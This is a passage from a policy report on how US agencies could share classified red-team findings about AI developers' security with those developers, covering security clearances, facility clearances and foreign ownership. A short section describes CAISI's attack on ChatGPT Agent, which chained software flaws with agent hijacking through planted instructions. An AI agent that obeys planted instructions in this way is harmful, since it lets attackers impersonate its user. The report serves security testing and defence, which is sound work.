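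In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, after which the plants will lead the drills and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* puts the cost of the new inspection programme at about half that of the old one. A wider proposal followed in June, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* lists information handling among the subjects it covers. The older, NRC-led test is probably the better model for AI, because a developer that led its own mock attack would gain little from having the NSA watch.

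### Intelligence-led tests of British banks

The Bank of England's CBEST programme, which began in 2014, avoids most of the secrecy problem by using private firms to run the tests. One accredited firm studies who might attack a particular bank and how. A second accredited firm then imitates their attacks on the bank's live systems, and only a small group at the bank knows about the test. The testers write a report for the bank, the bank writes a repair plan, and the regulators see the results and follow up on the repairs. The regulators also publish anonymised lessons for the rest of the industry.

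When a private firm tests a bank's security without using government secrets, the bank can show the report to any employee who needs it. The simulated attacker is weaker, though, because the firm can copy the known methods of a foreign spy service but can't use an undisclosed vulnerability to get through the bank's gateway.

CBEST also gives the regulator a central role, which could deter an AI developer from volunteering for a test. Banks have less reason to object because their supervisors can already inspect them and demand changes. No American regulator has comparable authority over an AI developer's security. The European Union has gone further than Britain by writing such tests into law. Since January 2025, its financial regulators have been able to require major institutions to undergo them, generally every three years.

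### CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent

An American agency has found flaws in an AI company's product and got them fixed without using security clearances. In July 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws. In certain circumstances, they would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

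CAISI's team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

From May to August 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The institute's team met with OpenAI's roughly every week and sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, and the institute then attacked them again.

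The one-day repair shows how quickly a company can act when its engineers can read the whole finding. It isn't a good guide to how long the forgotten service account and the gateway would take to fix, because CAISI tested a product that OpenAI controlled and could change on its own, and nothing in OpenAI's description of the work suggests that the agency had a secret tool to protect.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

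CAISI used to publish some of its results, but in June 2026 the administration told it to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction was to last while agencies carried out that month's executive order on AI. It came amid concern that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

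Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), points out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid them. Budd also reads the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers. The order's text is less clear, because it gives the director "such a determination", which could refer only to deciding which models count as covered frontier models.

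CAISI had not resumed publication by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It had no permanent leader, and two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to hand over key documents on its newer, voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

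None of these accounts describes a ban on telling a developer about flaws in its own product, so a repair like OpenAI's may still be possible. Other developers are worse off, because a company that builds a similar agent can't check for a flaw it has never heard of unless the first company publishes it. Private assessors have kept more freedom. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it could require narrow redactions in reports by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, but could not veto the reports. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors let it redact confidential information and request delays.

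### Would AI developers need a new law?

A developer and an agency could set up a voluntary version of Safeguards Information now. The testing agreement would specify who may read a finding, how the company vets those readers and stores the finding, and when the restrictions end. The company could discipline an employee who broke the rules, and the agency could stop working with a company that did.

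A contract can't make a leak a crime or override freedom-of-information law and court orders. The company would also have trouble vetting its staff as thoroughly as a nuclear plant can, because a private employer generally needs a law authorizing it to check fingerprints against the FBI's records. Nuclear plants have that authority under the fingerprinting provision of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress amended in 2005, as the NRC explained when it issued its Safeguards rules in 2008.

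The President could order a government-wide policy creating a category of controlled unclassified information for weaknesses at AI developers. Agencies would have to follow the policy, but it would not bind companies that hadn't agreed to it. The NRC can bind nuclear plants because they need its licence, but the frontier-model section of the June executive order cannot be used to create compulsory licensing. Binding companies without their agreement would therefore need an act of Congress.

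Congress has let uncleared staff in other industries see restricted security information. Aviation law protects "Sensitive Security Information", which airline and airport staff can read if their work requires it. Chemical plants had a similar category from 2007, but the programme it belonged to expired in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. Because a law for AI could also lapse, an AI developer should keep secrecy terms in its testing agreement even if Congress passes one.

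The strongest objection to a new category of restricted information is that, unlike the 2009 order on classification, it could cover what the company already knows. Safeguards Information covers a nuclear plant's own security plans, and a law carelessly modeled on it could stop an AI developer from telling a supplier, an insurer or the public about a weakness its own staff had found. A narrower law would cover only findings from government tests and would lift the restriction once the company had fixed the weakness.

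At least one bill in Congress could carry such a provision. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with added language on keeping AI models contained.

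## Clearing individual employees

The gateway tool and the intercepted message stay classified no matter how the agency labels the rest of the finding. If the tearline doesn't give the developer enough information to make the repair, someone there has to be told the classified details. US rules allow this in several ways.

| Route | Legal basis | Who sponsors or approves it | Level | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
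| Clearance through a cleared employer | Executive Orders 12829 and 12968 | The company asks and a government agency decides | Up to the company's own level | About 6.5 months for Secret and 8 for Top Secret, on average |
| Homeland Security's private-sector programme | Executive Orders 13549 and 13691 | A federal official nominates and a senior official approves | Normally Secret | Probably months, since the investigation is the same |
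| Temporary eligibility | Executive Order 12968 | The agency deciding on the full clearance | Up to Top Secret | Often weeks, if the first checks are clean |
| One-time read-in | An agency's general power to grant access | The agency that holds the secret | Whatever that agency allows | Possibly a day |
| Emergency disclosure | Executive Order 13526 | The head of the agency, or a delegate | Any | Immediate |

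### Clearances that last

Most people outside government get a clearance through their employer, under the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The company needs a clearance of its own, and the employee's access must be essential to a "classified contract". The manual's definition of that term covers any agreement that requires access to classified information, so a carefully drafted testing agreement should qualify even if the developer is volunteering for the test. The company must request no more clearances than the work needs, and it may not build a "cache" of cleared staff in case they are needed later.

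A company without its own clearance can try a programme that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2006 for people who protect critical infrastructure but are not government employees or contractors. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018), a federal official, such as a DHS security adviser, nominates someone for a Secret clearance and helps fill in a form to justify it. If a senior official agrees, the usual investigation begins. Older DHS criteria cover industry leaders, senior managers with the authority to make changes, and subject experts, so both an executive and a storage engineer might qualify.

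The developer may not have to show that it is critical infrastructure, because the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Clearances*, opens the application process to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". Executive Order 13691 of February 2015 (Federal Register, 2015) gave Homeland Security a further role in clearing people for cybersecurity work. Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, the department takes on duties much like those of a company's security officer.

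The programme's main drawback is that Executive Order 13549 limits access to Secret unless the sponsoring agency finds, case by case, that a person needs higher access. The report in the example is Top Secret and compartmented. The programme is also small. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) estimated 550 applicants a year, including state and local officials.

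It does not seem to be a priority either. The programme's advisory committee had nine vacant seats for non-federal members in July, according to SLTPS-PAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Homeland Security called the clearance process a significant, complex issue and deferred it to a later phase of the committee's work. One law-enforcement officer in Texas had been waiting eight months for a clearance.

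### Faster and narrower permissions

An agency can grant temporary eligibility before the investigation ends, as long as nothing adverse has turned up. It normally lasts no more than a year. Temporary Top Secret eligibility allows access to Top Secret information, but the authority in charge of a compartment decides whether to accept it. The applicant can't appeal if the agency withdraws the temporary eligibility. If a person already has a full Secret clearance, Executive Order 12968 lets an agency give them access to specific information at a higher level for up to 180 days.

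A one-time read-in lets a person without a standing clearance receive particular classified information on one occasion. In February 2018, for example, Homeland Security used one-day read-ins so that state election officials could attend a classified briefing. The legal basis for read-ins is less clear than for the other routes. The closest published basis is probably a clause in the eCFR manual that leaves agencies free to grant access to "any individual designated by them" under other executive orders. Those orders still require an eligibility decision, a non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, so a read-in is best understood as a very quick and narrow decision rather than an exemption.

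A read-in works well for an executive who has to approve an expensive repair. It works poorly for the engineer who designs the repair, because her questions will arise over several weeks and she would need new permission each time the answer was classified.

In an emergency, the 2009 order on classification lets the head of an agency or a delegate disclose classified information to people who aren't eligible for access, when this is necessary "to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland". The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and must promptly inform the agency the information came from. The information stays classified, so the recipients can't repeat it to colleagues.

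If foreign spies were copying the model's weights, an official could plausibly justify warning the developer as defence of the homeland. It would be much harder to justify on that ground a warning about a forgotten account found in a scheduled test. The emergency clause has the unusual advantage that its wording doesn't exclude foreigners, though an agency's own procedures might.

Canada's rules are more flexible. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness explained that Canada's intelligence service can sometimes disclose information to a person without a clearance as a "threat reduction measure". By law, the service must have reasonable grounds to believe that the country's security is under threat, and its response must be reasonable and proportionate. A 2024 law also allows some disclosures outside the federal government to build resilience against threats.

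The Canadian test therefore depends less on an emergency and more on whether telling someone would reduce a threat. The intercepted message would fit this test well, because a foreign service's interest in old accounts is a threat and the engineer who removes them can reduce it. The gateway tool would fit less well because it belongs to the testers, unless the service believed an adversary had found the same flaw.

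### From the questionnaire to continuous vetting

An ordinary clearance begins with the sponsor's request. The employee then fills in a long questionnaire, the SF 86, which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. The company's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. The employee also gives fingerprints and proves citizenship.

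Investigators then check records and, where necessary, interview the employee and people who know them. Top Secret requires a deeper investigation than Secret, and some agencies add a polygraph test. An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against national guidelines. If the decision is favourable, the employee signs a non-disclosure agreement in front of a witness. Whoever controls a compartment must separately approve access to it.

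The government keeps checking employees after it clears them. Continuous vetting, which has largely replaced reinvestigations every few years, searches records automatically and raises an alert when it finds something new, such as an arrest. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers. Companies complain that they can't tell how long an alert will take to resolve. An unresolved alert can prevent an employee from moving to a new contract or programme, so a person the developer was counting on may be unavailable when the red team delivers its report.

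### How long it takes and who pays

The newest official clearance times for industry cover April to June 2026 and come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations. The prices are from DCSA (2025) and took effect on 1 October 2026.

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
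| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |
| Price to the Department of War (formerly Defense), including the decision | $735 | $6,240 |
| Price to other agencies, for the investigation only | $455 | $5,890 |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation. More investigators would therefore solve less than half of the problem.

Older figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. With those cases excluded, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 156 days for a Secret clearance in industry. For the government as a whole, the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) gave 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025. Jones noted in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had earlier published the 92-day figure as 104 days and changed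 it without comment.

A quick improvement is unlikely. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026) shows DCSA's pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter. The council also reports that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision. That helps agencies fill positions, but it doesn't necessarily let new employees read classified information.

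DCSA bills government agencies, so the developer doesn't pay for the investigation. An agency can buy priority service for a Top Secret case for about $500 more, but not for a Secret case. Continuous vetting costs the Department of War $94.80 per person per year. At these prices, clearing eight people to Top Secret would cost the government $49,920, which is very little compared with the value of a leading model's weights. The company still has to pay a security officer's salary, and its engineers spend hours on forms and interviews.

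The main drawback of clearing individual employees is the eight-month wait. If the developer nominates no one until the report arrives, the first newly cleared employee might not learn how the testers got past the gateway until eight months later. The developer should nominate people when it signs the testing agreement, and ask the agency to seek temporary eligibility for them at the same time.

### Foreign nationals

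The citizenship rule excludes permanent residents but not naturalised citizens, so a foreign-born engineer with an American passport can apply for a clearance. Having relatives or contacts abroad may lengthen the investigation, and DCSA charges an extra $990 when it has to make inquiries overseas.

The one exception is a limited access authorisation. The government can grant it in "rare circumstances" to a foreigner with unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, if no American who has a clearance or could get one is readily available. The engineer who built the weight storage might have such skills, but she still couldn't read the report, because the authorisation doesn't cover Top Secret material or intelligence information at any level. It also excludes anything the government hasn't approved for release to her country. She can't get temporary eligibility either.

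The limited authorisation is almost useless for a finding like this one. It might help with a Secret report that described weaknesses but contained no intelligence, but an agency that could write such a report could probably also write an unclassified tearline.

### Citizens who would rather not

Some engineers who could get a clearance won't want one. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis, the research institute LawAI says drug rules may disqualify or discourage people from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. Cannabis is legal in California but not under federal law, and current users can't hold a clearance. LawAI suggests asking about a shorter period of past use or granting more waivers to experts who pose little risk.

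Other people will dislike telling the government about their debts and foreign friends, or reporting foreign travel for as long as they are cleared. The duty of secrecy lasts even longer, because the standard non-disclosure agreement, the SF 312, binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing. It also gives the government any money the signer earns from an unauthorised disclosure.

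People who join a compartment sign a second agreement, which adds prepublication review. They have to submit anything that might contain or describe the compartment's secrets, even fiction, to the government before publishing it. This duty may never affect a storage engineer, but it could be a real burden for a researcher who publishes papers on AI security, because reviewing a conference paper may take weeks and the deadline is fixed. The NSA's proposed clearances for AI cryptographers would make people whose careers depend on publishing choose whether to accept the same duty.

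### How much of a security team could qualify

There is no good public figure for how many of a developer's security staff are foreign, or how many would refuse a clearance. The percentages below are guesses, applied to the example's team of forty.

| Assumption | Hopeful | Middle | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are not American citizens | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the citizens who decline to apply | 10% | 20% | 30% |
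| Share of the applicants who withdraw or fail | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| People left out of forty | 29 | 20 | 12 |

Security engineers specialise, so twelve cleared people might not be enough, though they would be plenty if any of them could do any job. Suppose only three people on the team understand the weight storage well. With the middle assumptions, each has about a 50% chance of getting a clearance, so there's a 12% chance that none of them does. If the repair needs four specialisms with three experts in each, the chance that at least one specialism has no cleared expert rises to about 40%.

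The calculation treats each person's chances as independent. If a team recruited most of its storage engineers from one foreign university, the real risk for that specialty would be much higher than calculated. Before agreeing to a test, a developer can replace the guesses with its own numbers by privately asking staff whether they are citizens and whether they would be willing to apply for clearance. Employment lawyers should write those questions, since American law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

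### Whom to clear

The developer needs cleared people who can understand the finding, approve the repair and carry it out, which in the example means four roles. Clearing whoever is most senior would be a mistake. So would clearing the whole team, which the rule that numbers be kept to a minimum wouldn't allow anyway.

- A network engineer who knows the gateway, and can judge which other connections depend on it.
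- A storage engineer who manages accounts and permissions, and can design a repair that works even if the gateway fails.
- An analyst who searches logs for intruders, and would recognise traces of a similar tool.
- An executive who can spend the money and delay a product without explaining why to anyone uncleared.

The executive is the easiest of the four to forget, but the only one who can overrule a product deadline. The company might also add a lawyer, who would have to decide whether signs of a real intruder require an announcement to investors. A one-time read-in could be enough for the lawyer.

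One person per role is too few, because people leave. Assume 15% of the cleared staff leave each year and the company nominates a successor on the day of each departure. If the successor's Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, each role will be empty about 10% of the time. With four roles, at least one will be empty about a third of the time.

With two cleared people per role, at least one of the four roles would be uncovered only about 4% of the time, so the developer should aim for eight clearances. If turnover is 25% a year, four people would leave a gap half the time and eight would leave one about a tenth of the time. Holidays and unresolved vetting alerts make gaps more frequent, while temporary eligibility makes them less so.

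The developer may not keep a cache of cleared employees, so it will have to justify the four spares, which it can do by giving each of them a task in the testing agreement, such as covering nights or checking a colleague's repair. The agency may prefer to clear all eight but read in only four, and add a spare to the compartment when somebody leaves. Fewer people would then know the secret, but the spare couldn't catch a detail that a colleague misremembered. For a repair as expensive as replacing the gateway, it's worth reading in both the employee and the spare from the start.

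### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

AI developers have been recruiting people who used to have clearances. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published in November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director.

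The companies hired these people mainly to resist foreign spies. Anthropic told investors that job applicants using false identities have targeted it, and a former counterintelligence officer would know how to look for them. Such officers also know how agencies write and classify reports, which would help the developer negotiate a useful tearline.

Employees' old clearances don't let them read a red-team report today. When people leave an agency, it takes them off a compartment's access list, so even a former NSA director would have to be on the new list before hearing about the gateway tool. Someone who lost eligibility after a break in employment needs a new eligibility decision from the government.

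Someone who recently left a cleared job may have a much shorter wait. The Department of War takes up to two days to accept a person it has already vetted, if their eligibility is still current. The intelligence agencies can be slower. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* page, the process takes 9 to 12 months on average for applicants to the community's own jobs, and an existing clearance may not speed it up.

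Former officials are therefore good candidates for the executive's role, and some could fill the analyst's. But few of them will know why copy-07 can still read the weights or what would break if someone disabled copy-07. For that knowledge, the developer has to clear engineers who already run the system.

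## Clearing the company and its foreign ownership

Clearing eight employees is not enough to let them read the report. Their employer usually needs a facility clearance too, a government decision that the company may have access to classified information up to a stated level. Despite the name, the decision depends mostly on who owns and runs the company, and much less on its buildings.

### Sponsors, executives and storage

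A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. Under the manual in the eCFR, the request has to come from a government contracting office or from another company that already has a clearance. The sponsor must show that the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Red teams don't usually have contracting authority, so the NSA's testers would have to persuade their agency's acquisition staff to make the request. The manual allows sponsorship while the agency and the company are still negotiating an agreement.

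For most companies, DCSA then decides whether to clear the company. The company must be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Three of its officials need personnel clearances at the same level as the company's, Top Secret in the example.

- **The senior management official** has final authority over the cleared operation and can't delegate responsibility for it. At an AI developer, this would often be the chief executive.
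- **The facility security officer** runs the security programme from day to day, which includes handling clearance requests, training cleared staff and reporting problems to the government.
- **The insider threat official** runs a programme to detect employees who might misuse their access.

One person can hold more than one of these posts, but all three normally have to be American citizens.

DCSA also looks at anyone else who can influence the company's management, such as directors and majority shareholders. It may require them to get clearances, or it may let the board exclude them by passing a resolution that they won't see classified information and can't adversely affect the company's classified work. That would be much harder to say about an uncleared head of infrastructure who could refuse to pay for a new gateway than about a director who advises on marketing.

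A facility clearance also doesn't allow the company to keep secret documents. DCSA has to approve its storage separately. A developer without storage approval could send its cleared engineers to read the report at a government site. That would save money and leave no secret documents in the developer's offices to steal, but the engineers would have to go back whenever they forgot a detail.

### Time and cost

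DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances, and Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, quotes it as "unable to provide a timeline". The agency receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year, and as of December 2025 it was returning 67% of them as incomplete. The company's forms are due within 20 days of the start of the process.

The return rate has hardly changed since early 2023, when DCSA was rejecting 70% of packages for new or upgraded clearances. JD Supra attributed this to missing, incorrect or incomplete information, and reported that packages took an average of 2.5 rounds. DCSA responded by giving companies only one chance to correct a returned package before removing them from the queue, according to *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures* (2023). A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by collecting its bylaws and ownership records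 in advance. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, also advises choosing the security officer before the sponsor sends its request, because the request must include that person's contact details.

Clearing the company takes at least eight months in practice, because its executives must wait that long for their own Top Secret clearances. A developer starting from nothing should therefore allow about a year. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance sooner, but it doesn't have to.

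The government charges no fee for clearing a company, and most of the running cost is staff. As a rough guess, a security officer, an insider threat official and an administrator at $200,000 each, including benefits, would cost $600,000 a year. The company must inspect its own security programme every year, and the senior official must certify the result. Government reviewers also visit, sometimes unannounced, and may examine any area under the company's control. The company must also report suspected espionage to the FBI in writing. AI developers should probably do that anyway, but some will dislike being required to.

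### Foreign ownership, control or influence

DCSA won't clear a company if foreigners could use their power over it to get classified information or disrupt classified work. The official term for this power is foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It counts even if foreigners have never used it, and whether it comes from shares, loans, contracts or any other means.

The company describes its foreign ties on a questionnaire called the SF 328. These are the main things it has to disclose:

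- a foreign person or company owning 5% or more of any class of its shares
- its own holdings of 10% or more in foreign companies
- directors or executives who aren't American citizens, or who also work for foreign organisations
- any foreign power to choose its directors or control its decisions
- contracts with foreigners and debts to them
- one foreign customer providing 5% or more of its revenue or income, or all foreign customers together providing 30%
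- 10% or more of its voting shares held in a way that hides the real owner

Answering "yes" to a question doesn't disqualify the company, and a large AI developer will probably do so several times. DCSA then considers how much power the foreign interests have, whether a foreign government backs them, that government's record of spying on the United States, and how sensitive the information is. The standard remedies become stricter as foreign control grows.

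| Remedy | Typical case | What changes | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A foreign investor with no board seat and too few votes to win one | The board names the investor, and certifies each year that it is keeping the investor away from secrets | None |
| Security control agreement | A foreign investor with a board seat but not control | At least one cleared American outsider joins the board, and a committee of cleared directors oversees security | None |
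| Special security agreement | A foreign owner with control | Cleared outsiders must outnumber the owner's representatives on the board | Top Secret and compartmented information usually need a special finding that release serves the national interest |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | A foreign owner with control | Cleared Americans cast the owner's votes, and the owner keeps a say only in a few matters, such as selling the company | None |

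The special security agreement would be a poor fit for the example because the red-team finding is Top Secret and compartmented. Companies owned from Australia, Britain or Canada may not need the special finding. Other foreign-owned companies might have to either wait for the special finding or accept a proxy agreement, under which their owners would give up most of their control.

If a company's foreign ties change and it doesn't settle on a remedy, DCSA can invalidate its clearance. The company then can't win new classified contracts, though it may continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees.

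### How the remedies would apply to AI developers

Anthropic has many foreign investors but shows few signs of foreign control. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026 that valued the company at $380 billion (GIC, 2026). According to GIC, investors in the next round, in May, included MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and Singapore's Temasek. Zawya reported that the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in three rounds, the latest of which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

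At those valuations, investors in the February round together received about 8% of the company, and those in the May round just under 7%. A single foreign fund would have needed a large part of both rounds to reach 5%.

Voting rights matter more than the amount invested. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's November stock market listing, describes an unusual structure in which a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the big business partners mainly hold shares without votes. TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker, agreed to buy some of these non-voting shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that seven suppliers would buy $26 billion of them, with Google and Nvidia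 taking $10 billion each. That left at most $6 billion, well under 1% of the company, for TSMC Partners and the other four. Amazon's and Google's much larger stakes aren't a FOCI problem, because both companies are American.

On these facts, a board resolution would probably deal with the foreign shareholders. DCSA might spend longer on the trust and the founders' company. The manual defines a parent as an entity that holds a majority of another's voting securities. That arguably covers the founders' company, even though its single share has no economic value. Any trustee or co-founder who isn't an American citizen would need a formal exclusion, and it could be hard to certify that someone who helps choose the board has no influence over classified work.

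Going public also determines one answer on the questionnaire, because brokers hold most publicly traded shares in their own names and a listed company often can't say who the real owners are. A cleared developer also has to report any material change in its foreign ties and any talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. A company that raises money from foreign funds every few months would be updating the form constantly.

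OpenAI has a larger foreign shareholder, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11% of the company. That is above the questionnaire's threshold but far short of a controlling stake. A resolution could again be enough if SoftBank has no right to a board seat; otherwise, OpenAI would need a security control agreement.

Google has a different difficulty because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and a British chief executive, Demis Hassabis. A company organised under British law counts as a foreign interest even when an American company owns it, and an office outside the United States can't get an American facility clearance. If the engineer who understands a storage system works in London, the best route may be through GCHQ. The engineer could hold a British clearance and receive the finding from British officials,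 provided the NSA agreed to release it to them.

Other developers' overseas offices raise the same problem on a smaller scale. These offices usually share email, chat and administrator accounts with headquarters, so DCSA may want a plan from the company for keeping secrets off those systems.

### Which developers already have clearances

The government doesn't publish a list of cleared companies, and a company may not use its clearance in advertising, so the public evidence is mostly indirect. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon chose four developers in July 2025 to work on national security uses of AI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the relationship using records that *The Intercept* sued to obtain.

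| Developer | Evidence of classified work | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A subsidiary has had a place since 2022 on a Pentagon cloud contract that covers every classification level | At least one subsidiary almost certainly has a clearance |
| OpenAI | The Pentagon awarded its 2025 contract to a separate subsidiary, and OpenAI said in 2026 that cleared employees would support classified use | Very probably cleared, perhaps only through the subsidiary |
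| xAI | The Pentagon tested its models for classified systems | Its parent, SpaceX, launches classified satellites, but DCSA assesses parents and subsidiaries separately |
| Anthropic | The Pentagon used its models for classified work until a dispute in 2026 | Probably cleared during that work, with an uncertain future |

A model's use on a classified network is weak evidence that its developer has a clearance. A cloud company or defence contractor with its own clearance can run the model, and the developer's staff may never see the classified information that users type into it. A statement that the developer's employees have clearances is much stronger evidence, because they would normally need a cleared employer to get them.

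### Developers with no contract, or in a dispute

A developer that sells nothing to the military or the intelligence agencies may have no sponsor, even if it works with the government in other ways. Anthropic, for example, told the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) that its agreement with CAISI to test models before release was voluntary and unpaid. An agreement like that doesn't help with sponsorship unless the work requires classified information.

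Even an unpaid red-team agreement could solve this problem if it requires such access. The manual also allows a limited clearance for one narrowly defined agreement. The agency has to explain the compelling need, give its reasons for limiting the clearance and formally accept the risk. A limited clearance ends when the need does, and it would suit a single test well. Homeland Security can approve companies under its own critical-infrastructure programme, but other agencies don't have to treat that approval as a facility clearance.

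Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how a developer could lose its route into classified work. The company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it contested, and that the department was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the rest of the classified work would soon follow.

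If a company loses the work and no longer needs its clearance, DCSA may end the clearance. The company then has to return its classified documents or dispose of them as instructed. Getting a new clearance could be difficult. One condition is that the company must not pose an "unacceptable risk to national security interests". In a March court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, government lawyers called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk to national security". An official who wanted to refuse a facility clearance could reuse the phrase, though the lawyers weren't arguing about one.

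Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 set a general policy for such conflicts. It tells the heads of defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. The instruction to end contracts also covers subcontracts, so a developer can't easily avoid it by working under a cleared defence company. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the section as aimed at developers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

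The same section allows waivers of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. The possible grounds include "threat intelligence sharing", which would cover the intercepted message in the example. They also include "test and evaluation arrangements", which might cover the red-team exercise, although the phrase more naturally describes tests of AI systems the government wants to use. The list is only illustrative, so an agency head who wanted to include the exercise probably could. Breaking Defense thought the waiver would allow the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model.

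A waiver is still a weak basis for a testing programme. The agency head must personally report it to two of the President's senior advisers within 30 days, which will discourage an agency from seeking one for a company the President has attacked. The waiver also lasts only a year. If the company's executives need new Top Secret clearances, waiting for them leaves about four months to test the defences, brief the engineers and make the repairs. The agency should therefore seek the waiver before the company's existing clearance lapses.

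Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) summarised the company's warning to investors about how the dispute might harm its business. The harm to its security gets less attention. A government that considers a developer's models dangerous in foreign hands has good reason to help protect them, whatever it thinks of the developer's contract terms.

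### A cleared subsidiary

A developer with complicated ownership can put its classified work in a separate American subsidiary. The subsidiary has its own cleared executives, security officer and computers, and the parent's board formally excludes the parent from the subsidiary's classified information. OpenAI and Google do government business through subsidiaries. The arrangement suits a company that sells models to the government, because the subsidiary can install and support a model on a classified network without telling the parent how officials use it.

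A cleared subsidiary is poorly suited to handling a red-team finding. In the example, the forgotten account, the gateway and the weight storage all belong to the parent. The subsidiary's staff could read the report, but they couldn't log in to the storage or order a new gateway. The parent's engineers could do both, but the parent has promised to exclude them. The developer would have the same problem as with the two cleared readers, and the staff who could read the report would also work for a different company from the engineers who could act on it.

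The subsidiary could employ the people who need to know. The manual lets a company request clearances for its own employees and consultants, but not for anyone else's staff, so the storage engineer could join the subsidiary and do her usual job for the parent under a services contract. That contract should give the subsidiary the authority to order urgent security changes without explaining them, and a budget to pay for them. Without both, she would know about the gateway but be unable to get it replaced.

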